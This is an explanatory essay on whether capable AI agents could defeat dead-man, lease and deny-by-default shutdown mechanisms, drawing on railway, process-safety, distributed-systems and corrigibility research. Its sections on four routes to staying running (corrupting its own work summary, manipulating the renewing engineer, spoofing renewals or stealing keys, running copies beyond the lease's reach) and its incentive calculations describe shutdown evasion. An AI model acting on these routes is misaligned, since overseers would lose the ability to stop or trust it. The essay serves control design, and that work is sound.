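# Whether capable AI agents could defeat dead-man and deny-by-default mechanisms

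## How dead-man and deny-by-default mechanisms work

A dead-man mechanism stops a system when an expected signal or action from a person or controller ceases. The best-known example is the handle in the cab of an electric train. A spring pushes the handle up, and the driver has to hold it down for the train to run. If the driver faints or leaves the cab, the spring lifts the handle, which cuts power to the motors and applies the emergency brakes without anyone having to notice a problem.

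Process plants use the same idea without a driver. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety*, an article from a company that trains safety engineers, describes a shutdown valve that electric current keeps open. The current energizes a small pilot valve, which lets compressed air hold the main valve open against a spring. When the current stops, the air escapes and the spring closes the main valve. The plant's safety controller shuts the valve by switching the current off. A cut cable, a failed controller or a loss of air pressure also shuts it, because it stays open only while outside supplies of current and air continue. Engineers call this design de-energize-to-trip because loss of power or signal itself causes the trip, the moment at which a protective mechanism acts and stops the system.

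Engineers developed these devices for cases where equipment breaks or a person collapses. Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a university text on industrial protection, defines "fail-safe" as the ability of a device to enter its safe state upon specific faults, such as a loss of power or of a sensor signal. Some people who worry about AI safety now propose similar devices for AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little human involvement and direct access to tools such as code, files and web services. The usual list of faults does not include an agent's own conduct. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, writes that a train resists stopping only through its momentum, whereas a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it. Whether a dead-man mechanism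 would still work against such an agent depends on its parts and which of them the agent can affect.

### Deny by default, and permissions that expire

Computer security arrived at a related rule by a different argument. Under this rule, which security engineers now usually call deny by default, a system refuses every action that no one has expressly permitted. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. They called it "fail-safe defaults," credited it to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, and stated it as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion."

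The argument for denying by default is that it makes a designer's mistakes easier to notice. If the designer forgets to include an action on a list of permitted actions, the system refuses a legitimate user, who complains, and someone corrects the list. If the system instead uses a list of forbidden actions, a forgotten entry can give someone access they shouldn't have, and normal use may never reveal the gap. Saltzer and Schroeder assumed that the designers of any large system would give some objects too little thought, so they wanted the resulting errors to be easy to notice.

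Deny by default does little unless something checks every action. Saltzer and Schroeder made this a separate principle, "complete mediation", and told designers to be sceptical of schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since then. A permission that someone granted once and never reviewed has the same problem, and one remedy is to make it expire.

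A lease is a permission to run or act that expires at a set time unless someone renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) brought the idea into distributed computing to keep copies of files consistent across a network. A workstation that fetches a file from the central server also receives a lease on it, which might last ten seconds. During that time, the workstation may reuse its copy without asking the server, because the server will not let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. Once the lease expires, the workstation must ask again. If someone wants to change the file while the workstation has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for the lease to expire and then allows the change without having to reach the workstation.

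The same paper describes how a server can withdraw permission by not renewing it. For system files that nearly every machine uses, the server can periodically broadcast a single lease extension to all the machines. To change a file, it leaves that file out of the next broadcast and waits for the existing leases to expire, without contacting any of the holders.

A longer lease reduces checking traffic but lengthens the wait after a failure. If a machine reads a file *R* times a second and its lease lasts *t* seconds, one request covers the read that prompted it and about *Rt* more, so the number of requests falls by a factor of 1 + *Rt*. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second on their system. At that rate, a ten-second lease cuts checking traffic to about a tenth, and they calculated that the server's total load would be only 4.5 per cent higher than with a lease that never expired.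 Longer leases saved little more.

Gray and Cheriton's guarantee survives lost messages and crashed machines, but they state that it does not cover faulty clocks and certain other "Byzantine" failures, in which components keep running but behave wrongly or send misleading messages. A workstation with a slow clock will keep using a lease after it has expired on the server. The workstation also checks for itself whether its lease is still valid. Gray and Cheriton had no reason to worry about this, since it is sensible among machines that all follow the protocol. If an agent may have reason to continue, however, the check has to sit in something the agent does not control.

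### An AI agent on a one-hour lease

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its software. The agent runs on twelve rented machines, connects to outside systems through a single network gateway, and has a one-hour lease on its computing and network access.

The renewer is the person or body that decides whether to extend a lease. In this example, an engineer on duty reads a summary of the agent's last hour of work and, if she is satisfied, sends the renewal signal, the message that extends the lease. It carries a digital signature that only her key can produce. The signal goes to the enforcement point, the hardware or software that checks the lease and stops the system when it has lapsed. Here, that is a small program, running on a separate machine, that controls the gateway and the power to the other twelve machines. The reach of the lease is the set of machines, accounts and actions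 that stop working when it lapses, in this case the twelve machines and whatever passes through the gateway. The safe state is the condition a system goes into when it trips, which in this example means the gateway is closed and the twelve machines are switched off with their work saved.

Suppose the engineer renews the lease at 9:00, which extends it to 10:00. She receives the summary at 9:50. If she is satisfied and signs at 9:55, the lease extends to 10:55. If she dislikes what she reads, she does nothing. A renewal may also not arrive because she is ill or because the line between her office and the enforcement point has failed. Whatever the reason, if no valid renewal has arrived by 10:00, the program at the enforcement point closes the gateway, gives the machines a minute to write their work to disk, and cuts the power. If the engineer was only stuck in a meeting, she can restart the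 agent at 10:20, and the company loses twenty minutes.

The train and the valve have the same parts.

| Part | Train handle | Shutdown valve | Agent on a lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewer | Driver | Safety controller | Engineer on duty |
| Renewal signal | Pressure on the handle | Electric current | Signed message |
| Enforcement point | Switch under the handle, and the brakes | Pilot valve and spring | Program controlling power and gateway |
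| Reach | One train | One pipe | Twelve machines and one gateway |
| Safe state | Stationary, brakes on | Pipe closed | Disconnected and switched off |

In each of these mechanisms, the signal is only a proxy for what the designer cares about. Pressure on a handle is evidence of an alert driver, but an unconscious driver can slump forward and keep pressing. Railways responded by adding vigilance devices, which sound a buzzer every minute or so and apply the brakes unless the driver responds. This made the handle more like a lease, because the driver had to renew it at intervals instead of just holding on.

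The length of the lease limits how long an unwanted agent can keep running. If the engineer changes her mind *u* minutes after her last renewal, the agent has 60 − *u* minutes left, which is at most the full hour. A one-minute lease would cut the maximum to one minute, but it would need 1,440 renewals a day instead of 24, and no one will read 1,440 summaries a day. Gray and Cheriton could use ten-second leases because their renewer was a computer with very little to decide. A company that wants short leases will be tempted to have a program send the renewals, but the lease would then protect only against problems the program checks for.

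### Why cutting the signal gains an agent nothing

An off-button, by contrast, lets the system run until somebody presses it, so somebody has to notice the danger, decide to act and get to the button. Perez describes an accident at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, when a man fell at the foot of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without any of them pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

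Perez found a similar pattern in his survey of AI incidents. He had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 cases from a public database of harms, and they found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 cases he retained. The figure probably exaggerates how often stopping fails, since a system that someone halts before it does damage is less likely to appear in such a database. Still, where a stop had been possible and nobody made one, either the legal authority or the technical capacity to stop the system was missing. Under a lease, the system would shut off if nobody acted.

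The difference matters more when the agent itself may resist being stopped. It can defeat an off-button by disabling it, blocking the message or keeping the engineer away from her desk. With a lease, the same actions would make it stop at ten o'clock, when the lease runs out. To keep running, the agent needs a renewal to arrive, or it needs to be somewhere the lapse has no effect. Producing a valid message is usually much harder than blocking one, which is the real advantage of default-off designs. The drawback is that anyone able to interrupt the line, maliciously or by accident, can also stop the agent.

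### Four routes by which an agent might keep going

An agent might influence the conditions for renewing its lease. The engineer renews if the tests pass, customers have their service and nothing in the summary alarms her, and the agent's work affects all three. Some of this influence is harmless, since an agent that does its job well will have its lease renewed. But the agent could also leave the company's systems in such a state at 9:55 that stopping it would be ruinous, or it could distort the record of what it has done. Perez points out that an agent can corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to stop it, and this danger is clearest when the agent writes the summary itself.

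The agent might also manipulate the engineer into renewing, through argument, false reassurance or pressure. She would hold the right key and mean to sign, so no enforcement point could distinguish her renewal from a well-founded one. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege, under which a mechanism needs two keys held by different people, helps somewhat because the agent would have to mislead both of them. How much harder that is depends on whether the second person looks at anything the first did not.

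An agent could also spoof the renewal signal, so that the enforcement point accepts a renewal the renewer never sent. Interfering with the enforcement point or its clock has the same result, because the system treats an expired lease as live. Checking for this exposure takes several steps, as Saltzer and Schroeder show with the example of whether a user named O'Hara could read a certain file. One has to find out whether O'Hara has access, whether he can change the list of those who have access, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. For the agent, the corresponding questions are whether it can renew its own lease, change whose key is accepted, or edit the program that decides whether the lease is valid. An agent that maintains a company's software might well be responsible for maintaining that program too.

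The last route is to act where the lease does not apply. A copy of the agent might be running on a thirteenth machine, or a task that it set up earlier might be waiting on another firm's service. At ten o'clock the twelve machines shut down as designed, but the activity continues elsewhere. Perez treats this as a defining difficulty of stopping AI agents, because many parties control the models, tools and cloud services involved, and a stop at one point may leave the rest running. A train does not pose this problem, because it is only in one place and its brakes stop all of it.

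These routes call for different defences, and a mechanism that is strong against one may be weak against the others. A better signature scheme does not help if the agent has persuaded an engineer. Proposals to build the lease into computing chips could help against spoofing and with part of the problem of reach, but they do not address persuasion either.

### When stopping does harm

Switching off the twelve machines loses the company some work but hurts nobody. Shutting down many other systems can be dangerous. Lundteigen describes the safe state of equipment as one in which the risk of harm is sufficiently reduced or eliminated, and that state depends on the equipment and what it is doing at the time. An oil and gas facility should generally shut down. Some chemical plants have to keep operating until a reaction is complete, because interrupting it could let it run out of control. A nuclear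 plant has to keep its cooling water moving, and an aircraft has to fly on to an airport.

When a plant does have to shut down, the order of the steps matters. On the offshore installations that Lundteigen describes, a process shutdown closes the relevant valves and stops rotating machinery but leaves the electricity on. An emergency shutdown also cuts the main power, starts an emergency generator and disconnects nonessential equipment. In the most serious cases, the system then disconnects the remaining batteries after a delay, leaving the facility without power. Each level of shutdown also triggers the levels below it. Perez uses the same industry to describe the "sequenced" stop, in which trained operators have to shut the plant down in stages because an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent.

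Some of these steps can happen without a signal or power. A spring can close a valve on its own, but starting a pump, injecting a chemical that slows a reaction or opening a motor-driven relief valve takes power. Risknowlogy calls designs that need power to act energize-to-trip. Engineers may have to give them backup power and must test them more often, because the safety action may not happen if the power fails when it is needed. If an AI agent were running a plant of this kind, a lapsed lease would have to transfer control to another system, with its own power supply, that could take the plant through its shutdown sequence, rather than simply cut everything off.

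Even the software agent has a mild form of the problem. If it loses power while moving records between two databases, the company may be left with two incomplete copies, which is why the example allowed a minute for saving work. During that minute the agent runs on an expired permission, and the longer this period is, the less protection the lease provides. It would be safer to give the cleanup to a separate, much simpler program. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that when an owner revokes access to a file someone is using, letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off at once may be severely disruptive.

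The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state", but, as Perez observes, it does not define a safe state. Somebody has to do that for each use before the lease lapses. Where no state is safe in every circumstance, Lundteigen advises choosing the one that suits the most critical mode of operation. She also notes that fail-safe devices tend to trip more often when nothing is wrong, which industry accepts because it puts safety ahead of production. When an agent runs on a lease, the organisation that employs the renewer bears the losses from these needless stops. If each one is expensive, the renewer has a standing reason to sign without reading closely, even if the agent does nothing to deceive her.

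## Why reliability against random faults does not carry over to an adaptive system

Before a plant relies on a shutdown valve, its engineers have to show that the valve is likely enough to close when needed. The general standard for this discipline, called functional safety, is IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety equipment in any industry. IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants. A company could use the same method to estimate how likely the enforcement point of an AI agent's lease is to work when needed. The estimate would be a fair guide to failures such as stuck relays and burnt-out power supplies, but a poor guide to failures caused by an adaptive system, which can model the mechanism meant to stop it and choose its actions accordingly.

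### How engineers calculate the chance of failure

Engineers first list what can go wrong, estimate how often and how badly, and compare the result with the risk they are prepared to accept. Safety equipment has to remove the excess risk, and Lundteigen explains how engineers translate that requirement into one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). If a plant needs the safety function no more than about once a year, the SIL limits the probability that the function fails when needed. The limit is one in ten at SIL 1 and falls tenfold with each level, to one in ten thousand at SIL 4. If the plant needs the function more often, the SIL instead limits the rate of dangerous failures, from one per 100,000 hours at SIL 1 to one per 100 million hours at SIL 4.

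Rausand's university lecture slides, *Reliability of Safety Systems*, classify failures by effect and by cause. A failure is dangerous if it can leave safety equipment unable to act, and safe otherwise. For the software agent with twelve rented machines, a relay that sticks closed and keeps the machines powered after the lease lapses has failed dangerously. A relay that opens for no reason has failed safely, although it interrupts the company's work. Random hardware failures are caused by ageing and stress. Systematic failures follow deterministically from a particular cause, such as a mistake in the specification or a software bug that mishandles 29 February. They recur until someone changes the design or the procedure.

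Some dangerous failures show up at once because the equipment monitors itself. Others, such as a stuck relay, may stay hidden until someone needs the relay to open or until the next proof test, when staff check for hidden faults. These dangerous undetected failures dominate the calculation in Lundteigen and Rausand's teaching material, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*.

Suppose such failures occur at a constant rate *λ*, and staff test the equipment every *τ* hours and return it to as-new condition. The probability that it has failed by *t* hours after a test is 1 − e^(−*λt*), which is close to *λt* when *λt* is small. This probability rises from zero to about *λτ* between tests, so its average is about *λτ*/2. Engineers call this average the average probability of failure on demand. A demand is any event that requires the safety function to act. With one failure per million hours and a yearly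 test, *τ* is 8,760 hours and the average is 0.0044, or one failure in about 230 demands.

To lower the probability of failure, a designer can add a second channel, another set of parts that can trip the system on its own. The system then fails to trip only if both channels have failed at the same time. If they fail independently, the average probability of this is (*λτ*)²/3, or 0.000026. This is slightly more than the square of 0.0044, because both channels are most likely to have failed late in the interval, just before the test.

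Real channels are rarely fully independent. Two relays may come from the same bad batch or sit in the same overheated cabinet. Engineers therefore assume that some fraction *β* of failures disables both channels together, and they treat these shared failures as failures of one extra component. If *β* is 10%, shared failures alone contribute 0.00044 and the total is about 0.00046, roughly eighteen times higher than with independent channels. A third channel would barely help, since shared failures would still contribute 0.00044.

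| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | SIL range |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | SIL 2 |
| Two channels, fully independent | 0.000026 | SIL 4 |
| Two channels, 10% of failures shared | 0.00046 | SIL 3 |

A full rating takes more than this formula, which has no term for design mistakes. Lundteigen notes that the required level also determines which design principles and working methods engineers must use to prevent systematic errors.

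### What changes when something can choose the failure

In *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, Lundteigen (2026) follows the International Electrotechnical Vocabulary in defining reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and "under given conditions". Her examples of conditions include the surroundings, the level of stress and human error. These can all be severe, but none responds to the state of the safety equipment.

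Lundteigen and Rausand also interpret 0.0044 as the fraction of time the equipment is out of action, about 38 hours a year. That fraction equals the chance of failure on demand only if demands arise independently of whether the equipment is working. This assumption is reasonable for a pressure surge, because a stuck relay does not make a surge more likely. But an agent that could tell when the relay was stuck might act only during those 38 hours. The shutdown would then almost certainly fail when the engineer needed it, even though the relay would be as reliable as before.

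Repairs produce the same problem on a larger scale. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the effect of taking a month to repair a two-channel system while the plant keeps running without protection. The repairs add 0.00146 to the average, 57 times the contribution from hidden faults. The two authors advise against running unprotected during repairs even when demands are random. The average hardly matters against an agent that can read the maintenance schedule, because the agent can act during the month when there is no protection.

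Independence between channels is also harder to defend. Engineers base the shared fraction, *β*, on past breakdowns. For example, *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), part of a project on accident risk in the petroleum industry, bases its values on operational experience. Such records cannot show how often two channels would fail together if an adaptive system were looking for a weakness they shared. If two enforcement points run the same software, one exploitable bug may open both. If it does, *β* is 100% and the probability returns to 0.0044, the same as with one enforcement point. Two enforcement points of different design would do better, but there is no published figure for how much better.

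Lundteigen describes how plants also rely on emergencies occurring independently. The safety functions within one system usually share a controller, so a single fault can disable them all. Engineers generally accept this because each function responds to a different emergency, and the emergencies are unlikely to coincide. An agent with wide enough access to a plant could cause several at once.

Reliability calculations also assume a constant failure rate. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a part that fails twice per million hours. With yearly testing, one such part would go about 56 years before a test found that it had failed, but an installation with 25 of them could expect to find a failure roughly every two years. Engineers can therefore estimate the rate by watching many similar parts. A weakness in software has no comparable rate. It may cause no failures for ten years, until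 something finds it, and then cause one at every attempt. Ten years without a failure are therefore poor evidence that the weakness is harmless, although they would be good evidence that a relay is reliable. How often the mechanism fails can also change when nobody has touched it, because the company may replace the agent with a more capable model.

Systematic failures therefore deserve much more weight than they have in the calculation. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Anderson and Needham reviewed surveys of bank systems and electricity meters and found that most security failures came from people exploiting mistakes in design and management. An adaptive system can look for such mistakes, whereas random wear would expose them only occasionally.

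### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

Anderson and Needham, two Cambridge computer scientists, wrote about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers prove who they are. They compared ordinary engineering, which they called programming Murphy's computer, with programming Satan's computer, which is under an opponent's control. In a later foreword, Schneier (2001) describes Murphy's computer as one on which a program must work despite random errors and mistakes. Satan's computer gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

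Their evidence is that experts keep getting very small programs wrong. A typical protocol has two to five messages, yet researchers took twelve years to notice a disastrous flaw in one published in 1982, and seventeen years to find one in a protocol that Needham had helped design in 1978. In another example, which resembles a lease, a protocol issued temporary keys so that access would end at a set time. An intruder could keep a key valid past that time without breaking any encryption, through a flaw that testing for worn parts would not have revealed.

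The seventeen-year figure needs a qualification. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, points out that Needham and Schroeder had assumed an intruder who controlled every communication path but was not a legitimate participant. They called this assumption "the only safe one". The attack that broke their protocol needs a dishonest participant. On that reading, the protocol did what its designers promised, and people later worried about a different kind of opponent. An AI agent on a lease is a participant because it has accounts, does legitimate work and exchanges messages with the systems around it, so a proof that covers only outsiders would not cover it.

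Satan's computer is a worst case, and a real agent has limited knowledge and may have no wish to interfere. However, the problem does not require malice. An agent that tries many ways to finish a task and keeps whatever works could find a weakness in its lease without any plan to escape. Experiments are needed to determine how close any actual system comes to the worst case.

### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

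Computer scientists had already drawn a similar distinction for machines that must agree with one another. In a crash fault, a component stops and sends nothing. In a Byzantine fault, the kind that Gray and Cheriton's guarantee left out, the component keeps running and may send different messages to different recipients. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals camped around an enemy city. The generals must agree by messenger whether to attack, and some of them may be traitors.

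With three generals, a single traitor can defeat any procedure for reaching agreement. Suppose a lieutenant receives the order "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant says the commander told him "retreat". One of them is lying, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. Lamport and colleagues proved that more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal, so tolerating *m* traitors requires at least 3*m* + 1 generals. If the generals sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, the loyal ones can agree however many traitors there are.

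A missing message is much easier to handle than a false one. A traitorous commander might send no order at all, so Lamport and colleagues gave the lieutenants a default order, "retreat", to follow if nothing arrives in time. This default works like a dead-man mechanism. Detecting a missing message requires a known limit on how long messages can take and clocks that nearly agree. A lease handles crash faults in the same way, because the mechanism trips when renewals stop. However, a Byzantine fault can produce a message that the enforcement point accepts as a renewal.

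Byzantine faults can happen without an enemy. All Things Distributed's *Back-to-Basics Weekend Reading* (2017) traces the problem to a 1978 paper on a fault-tolerant computer for controlling aircraft. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a weak signal on a wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. They also discuss how to design signatures. Multiplying by a secret number is enough to protect against what they call "Random Malfunction", since a broken processor could produce the right answer only by luck. Protecting against "Malicious Intelligence", they say, is a cryptography problem. Both kinds of signature do the same job, but the evidence that would justify trusting one would not justify trusting the other.

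The general result suits an adaptive system better than a failure rate does, because it holds whatever the traitors do. But somebody still has to justify the assumed limit on the number of traitors. Three enforcement points running identical software may all become traitors through the same bug. Lamport and colleagues also note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their method ensures only that all the processors use the same value. Several enforcement points could therefore agree on a renewal that the engineer should never have signed.

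### A small chance, repeated every hour

A lease has to work at every renewal, so small chances of failure add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent on a one-hour lease tries to spoof the renewal signal every hour, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. In 30 days it makes 720 attempts. The chance that they all fail is 0.999 to the power 720, or about 49%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 51%.

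The one-in-a-thousand chance is hourly, so it should be compared with the limits on dangerous failures per hour. Even SIL 1 allows no more than one in 100,000 hours, which makes one in a thousand a hundred times too high. It is lower than the earlier figure of 0.0044, but that figure was for a function that a plant needs about once a year. To keep the chance of any success over 30 days below 1%, each hourly attempt would need a chance of success below about one in 72,000.

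The 0.1% stands in for mistakes in how digital signatures are implemented or used, such as a poorly kept key or a bug in the program that checks renewals. It is not the chance of guessing a signature, which a sound scheme makes negligible. Anderson and Needham observed that real attacks rarely confront the encryption algorithm directly.

The 51% depends on the attempts being independent, and they may not be. Suppose a spoof works only if the checking program has a particular bug, and there is a 0.1% chance that it does. If the first attempt failed, the other 719 would fail too, so the chance of success over the month would stay at 0.1%. Learning could instead raise the chance above 51%. A relay is no more likely to stick today because it did not stick yesterday, but an agent may learn something from a rejected message. If it learned enough from its first hundred failures to double its chance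 on each later attempt, the monthly figure would rise from 51% to about 74%.

The 51% figure also holds only if nobody notices the failures. Suppose each failed attempt has some chance of alerting the company, which then shuts the agent down.

| Chance that a failed attempt alerts the company | Chance that a spoof succeeds within 30 days |
|---|---|
| 0 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 38% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% |
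| 100% | 0.1% |

Noticing one failed attempt in ten cuts the risk about fiftyfold, while making each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, with nobody watching, would cut it only to 7%. In this example, a good record of rejected renewals and a person who acts on it reduce the risk more than a moderate improvement in the check itself. The enforcement point could also trip whenever it rejects a renewal, but then a noisy line would stop the agent too. The table is not a forecast, because an agent that expected to be caught might wait and make one well-prepared attempt instead of 720 careless ones.

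While the engineer is willing to renew, a spoofed renewal gives the agent only what she would have granted anyway. If she refuses at 9:55, the agent has one chance to spoof a renewal before ten o'clock, and it would need another success an hour later. If it has never tried before, its chance of getting past even the first refusal is therefore 0.1%, far below 51%. The larger figure is worrying because the agent can rehearse. An agent that has been trying all month may already have found a method that works, and if that method is repeatable, its chance of success after the refusal is much higher than 0.1%.

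### What the fail-safe default still rules out

The default still has value, as a case from satellite television shows. Anderson and Needham describe broadcasters who sent a message over the air to disable a customer's viewing card when the customer stopped paying. Hackers altered the decoder to block the message, and the card kept working. If the card had instead run on a lease renewed by a message each month, blocking messages would only have made it stop working sooner.

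A lease removes that whole class of attack. Repeated attempts do not weaken the protection, and an agent cannot learn to get past it by blocking more messages. The claim is therefore stronger than any failure probability, as long as the enforcement point trips when the signal stops.

Ordinary reliability still matters under that condition. If the enforcement point is out of action for 38 hours a year, the agent can keep running during those hours without defeating anything. The calculated probability therefore remains useful as a rough minimum for the risk, and a designer would also be mistaken to ignore worn relays because the agent might be clever.

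The standards also address threats other than random faults. *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* (Cusimano and Gale, 2018) reports that the 2016 edition introduced two security requirements. The plant must carry out a security risk assessment to find the weaknesses of its safety system, and the design must provide "the necessary resilience against the identified security risks". According to *How Secure Is Your Safety Instrumented System SIS*, a page from the industrial safety firm exida, the assessment should cover intentional attacks on the hardware and the application programs. In 2017, the Triton malware reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant.

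Neither requirement, as Cusimano and Gale quote them, sets a numerical target like those for random failures. They add that the guidance the standard refers to is 479 pages long and does not say concisely how to comply. The assessment depends heavily on which threats the assessors think to list. In a chemical plant, they would look for intruders and careless contractors, because the reactor cannot plan an attack on its own shutdown valve. An assessment for an AI agent would have to list the equipment under control, which is the agent itself, as a possible attacker.

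## When an agent gains by keeping its own permission alive

A security assessment that lists the agent as a possible attacker must also cover what the agent would gain from an attack. Decision theory, the study of how choices follow from beliefs and preferences, provides a way to calculate this. When decision theorists say that an artificial agent "values" or "prefers" something, they mean only that it chooses as though it did, much as a chess program plays as though it wanted to win.

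### How much a renewal is worth

Let *V* be the difference in value, for the agent, between continuing and stopping. The engineer renews with probability *q* if the agent makes no attempt to influence her or the mechanism. Suppose some action would raise that probability to *q′* at a cost of *c*, in the same units as *V*. The action adds (*q′* − *q*)*V* to the value the agent can expect, so it pays whenever

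(*q′* − *q*)*V* > *c*.

An agent with an unfinished task has a positive *V* even without a survival instinct, because it cannot finish the task after it stops. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with co-author Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

Suppose the software agent's task is worth 100 if completed and nothing otherwise. The task needs ten more renewals, and the engineer grants each with a probability of 95%. The chance that she grants all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the task's expected value is about 60. Full control of the renewals would raise this to 100. The agent would therefore gain from taking control if doing so lost it less than about 40 in value, even though the engineer is very likely to grant any single renewal.

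An agent that obtains the engineer's signing key controls all ten renewals and gains 40. Forging a single renewal and leaving the other nine to chance would add only about 3.

The incentive also depends on how the agent's objective values partial work. If the agent earned 10 for each hour it completed, instead of 100 for the whole task, it could expect to earn 76 without interfering and could gain at most 24 more by interfering. A company can therefore weaken the incentive by dividing a long task into parts that are rewarded separately.

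### Whether shorter leases make it worse

Shortening the lease from an hour to half an hour would double the number of renewals in the same task. Whether this gives the agent more to gain from keeping its permission alive depends on the chance that each renewal is refused.

| Lease | Chance of refusal at each renewal | Chance of finishing | Most the agent can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour, ten renewals | 5% | 60% | 40 |
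| Half an hour, twenty renewals | 5% | 36% | 64 |
| Half an hour, twenty renewals | 2.5% | 60% | 40 |

If the engineer refuses only when the agent has done something wrong, cutting the lease from an hour to half an hour about halves the chance of refusal at each renewal, and the agent's incentive to keep its own permission alive stays the same. If renewals fail because she is away from her desk or misreads a summary, each renewal carries that risk however short the lease is, so a shorter lease gives the agent more to gain. In practice, renewals will fail for both kinds of reason.

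Shorter leases can deter an agent that has to interfere with each renewal separately. Suppose each interference reduces the agent's payoff by 3. On the one-hour lease, securing all ten renewals gains it 40 and loses it 30, for a net gain of 10. On the half-hour lease with a 2.5% chance of refusal, securing all twenty still gains it only 40 but loses it 60, for a net loss of 20. A stolen key removes this protection, because the agent only has to steal it once.

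### The same calculation for an off-button

The inequality also applies to an off-button if *q* is the chance that nobody presses it. *V* does not change, because the task is worth the same. The main difference is in *c*, which is usually higher for forging a renewal than for blocking a press. A dead-man mechanism therefore makes it harder for the agent to keep running, but running is worth just as much to it.

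A lease may also give the agent more to gain from interfering. Suppose that, of the 5% of renewals that fail, 2 percentage points come from accidents such as lost messages. With an off-button, those accidents would not stop the agent, so it would have a 74% chance of finishing its task and only 26 to gain from interfering, compared with 40 on the lease. A company that moves from a button to a lease should therefore check that the added difficulty of interfering outweighs the added gain.

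Most of the theory concerns shutdown buttons. In 2015, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the term "corrigibility" for an agent's willingness to let its operators correct it or turn it off. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) lists the five requirements that Soares and colleagues set for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, and have no incentive to cause it. Any sub-agents or successors it builds should also obey shutdown commands. In all other respects, it should pursue its normal goals.

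Soares and colleagues found that none of the designs they considered met the requirement on sub-agents, and they left the problem open. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, those designs could at most make an agent indifferent between disabling its off-switch and switching itself off. Later researchers have tried to change how the agent interprets a refusal or how much it values continuing.

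### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose making the agent unsure of what people want. In their game, a robot is considering an action with value *U* to a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot tries to maximise value for the human but does not know *U*.

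Suppose the robot gives *U* an 80% chance of being +10 and a 20% chance of being −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 4. Waiting has an expected value of 8, because a rational human will stop the action if it would do harm, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot gives *U* some chance of being positive and some chance of being negative.

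The result depends on the human's decisions being good evidence about *U*. If the robot is certain of *U*, it will wait only if it believes the human never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring is sometimes wrong. They say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the child an off-switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related result for humans who are not fully rational. The robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain what the human wants, although uncertainty alone may not be enough.

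A lease weakens the evidence about *U* because it can lapse through either a human's refusal or an accident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish a human switching the robot off from lightning doing so, since only the human's choice gives the robot information about *U*.

This can matter even if accidents are rare. Suppose a more confident robot gives *U* a 98% chance of being +10 and a 2% chance of being −20. Acting at once is worth 9.4, and waiting for a rational human is worth 9.8. If there is also a 5% chance that an accidental lapse stops the robot, waiting is worth only 9.31, so the robot would do slightly better by bypassing the lease, even though its only aim is to serve the human. A company can reduce this effect by restarting the agent quickly after an accident, so the task is only delayed.

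### When the agent has the wrong objective

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an AI system learns what a person wants while acting on that person's behalf. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that an agent built this way obeys only if its designers have correctly described the range of possible human preferences.

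In Carey's example, the AI system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows what the risky option is worth and can advise the system. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error. A system with this error evaluates the loss of 50 as a gain of 54, so it takes the risky option whatever the human advises. The loss of 50 therefore happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the 2 the system can gain at best.

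Letting the human order a shutdown partway through does not help, because the faulty system's calculations give it no reason to obey. Hard-coding the system to stop on instruction lets the human achieve an average result of 0.9. But when Carey adds a path that bypasses the point where the human can intervene, the faulty system takes it and the losses return.

An enforcement point on a separate machine is a hard-coded stop of this kind. It works even if the agent has misunderstood its purpose, provided the lease covers every path the agent could use. Carey argues for safety measures that rely on only one small, verified module being correct. A short program that controls the power is easier to check than everything an agent might believe about human preferences. The off-switch game therefore provides a reason for some agents not to attack a lease, but the lease is still needed.

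### How general the incentive is

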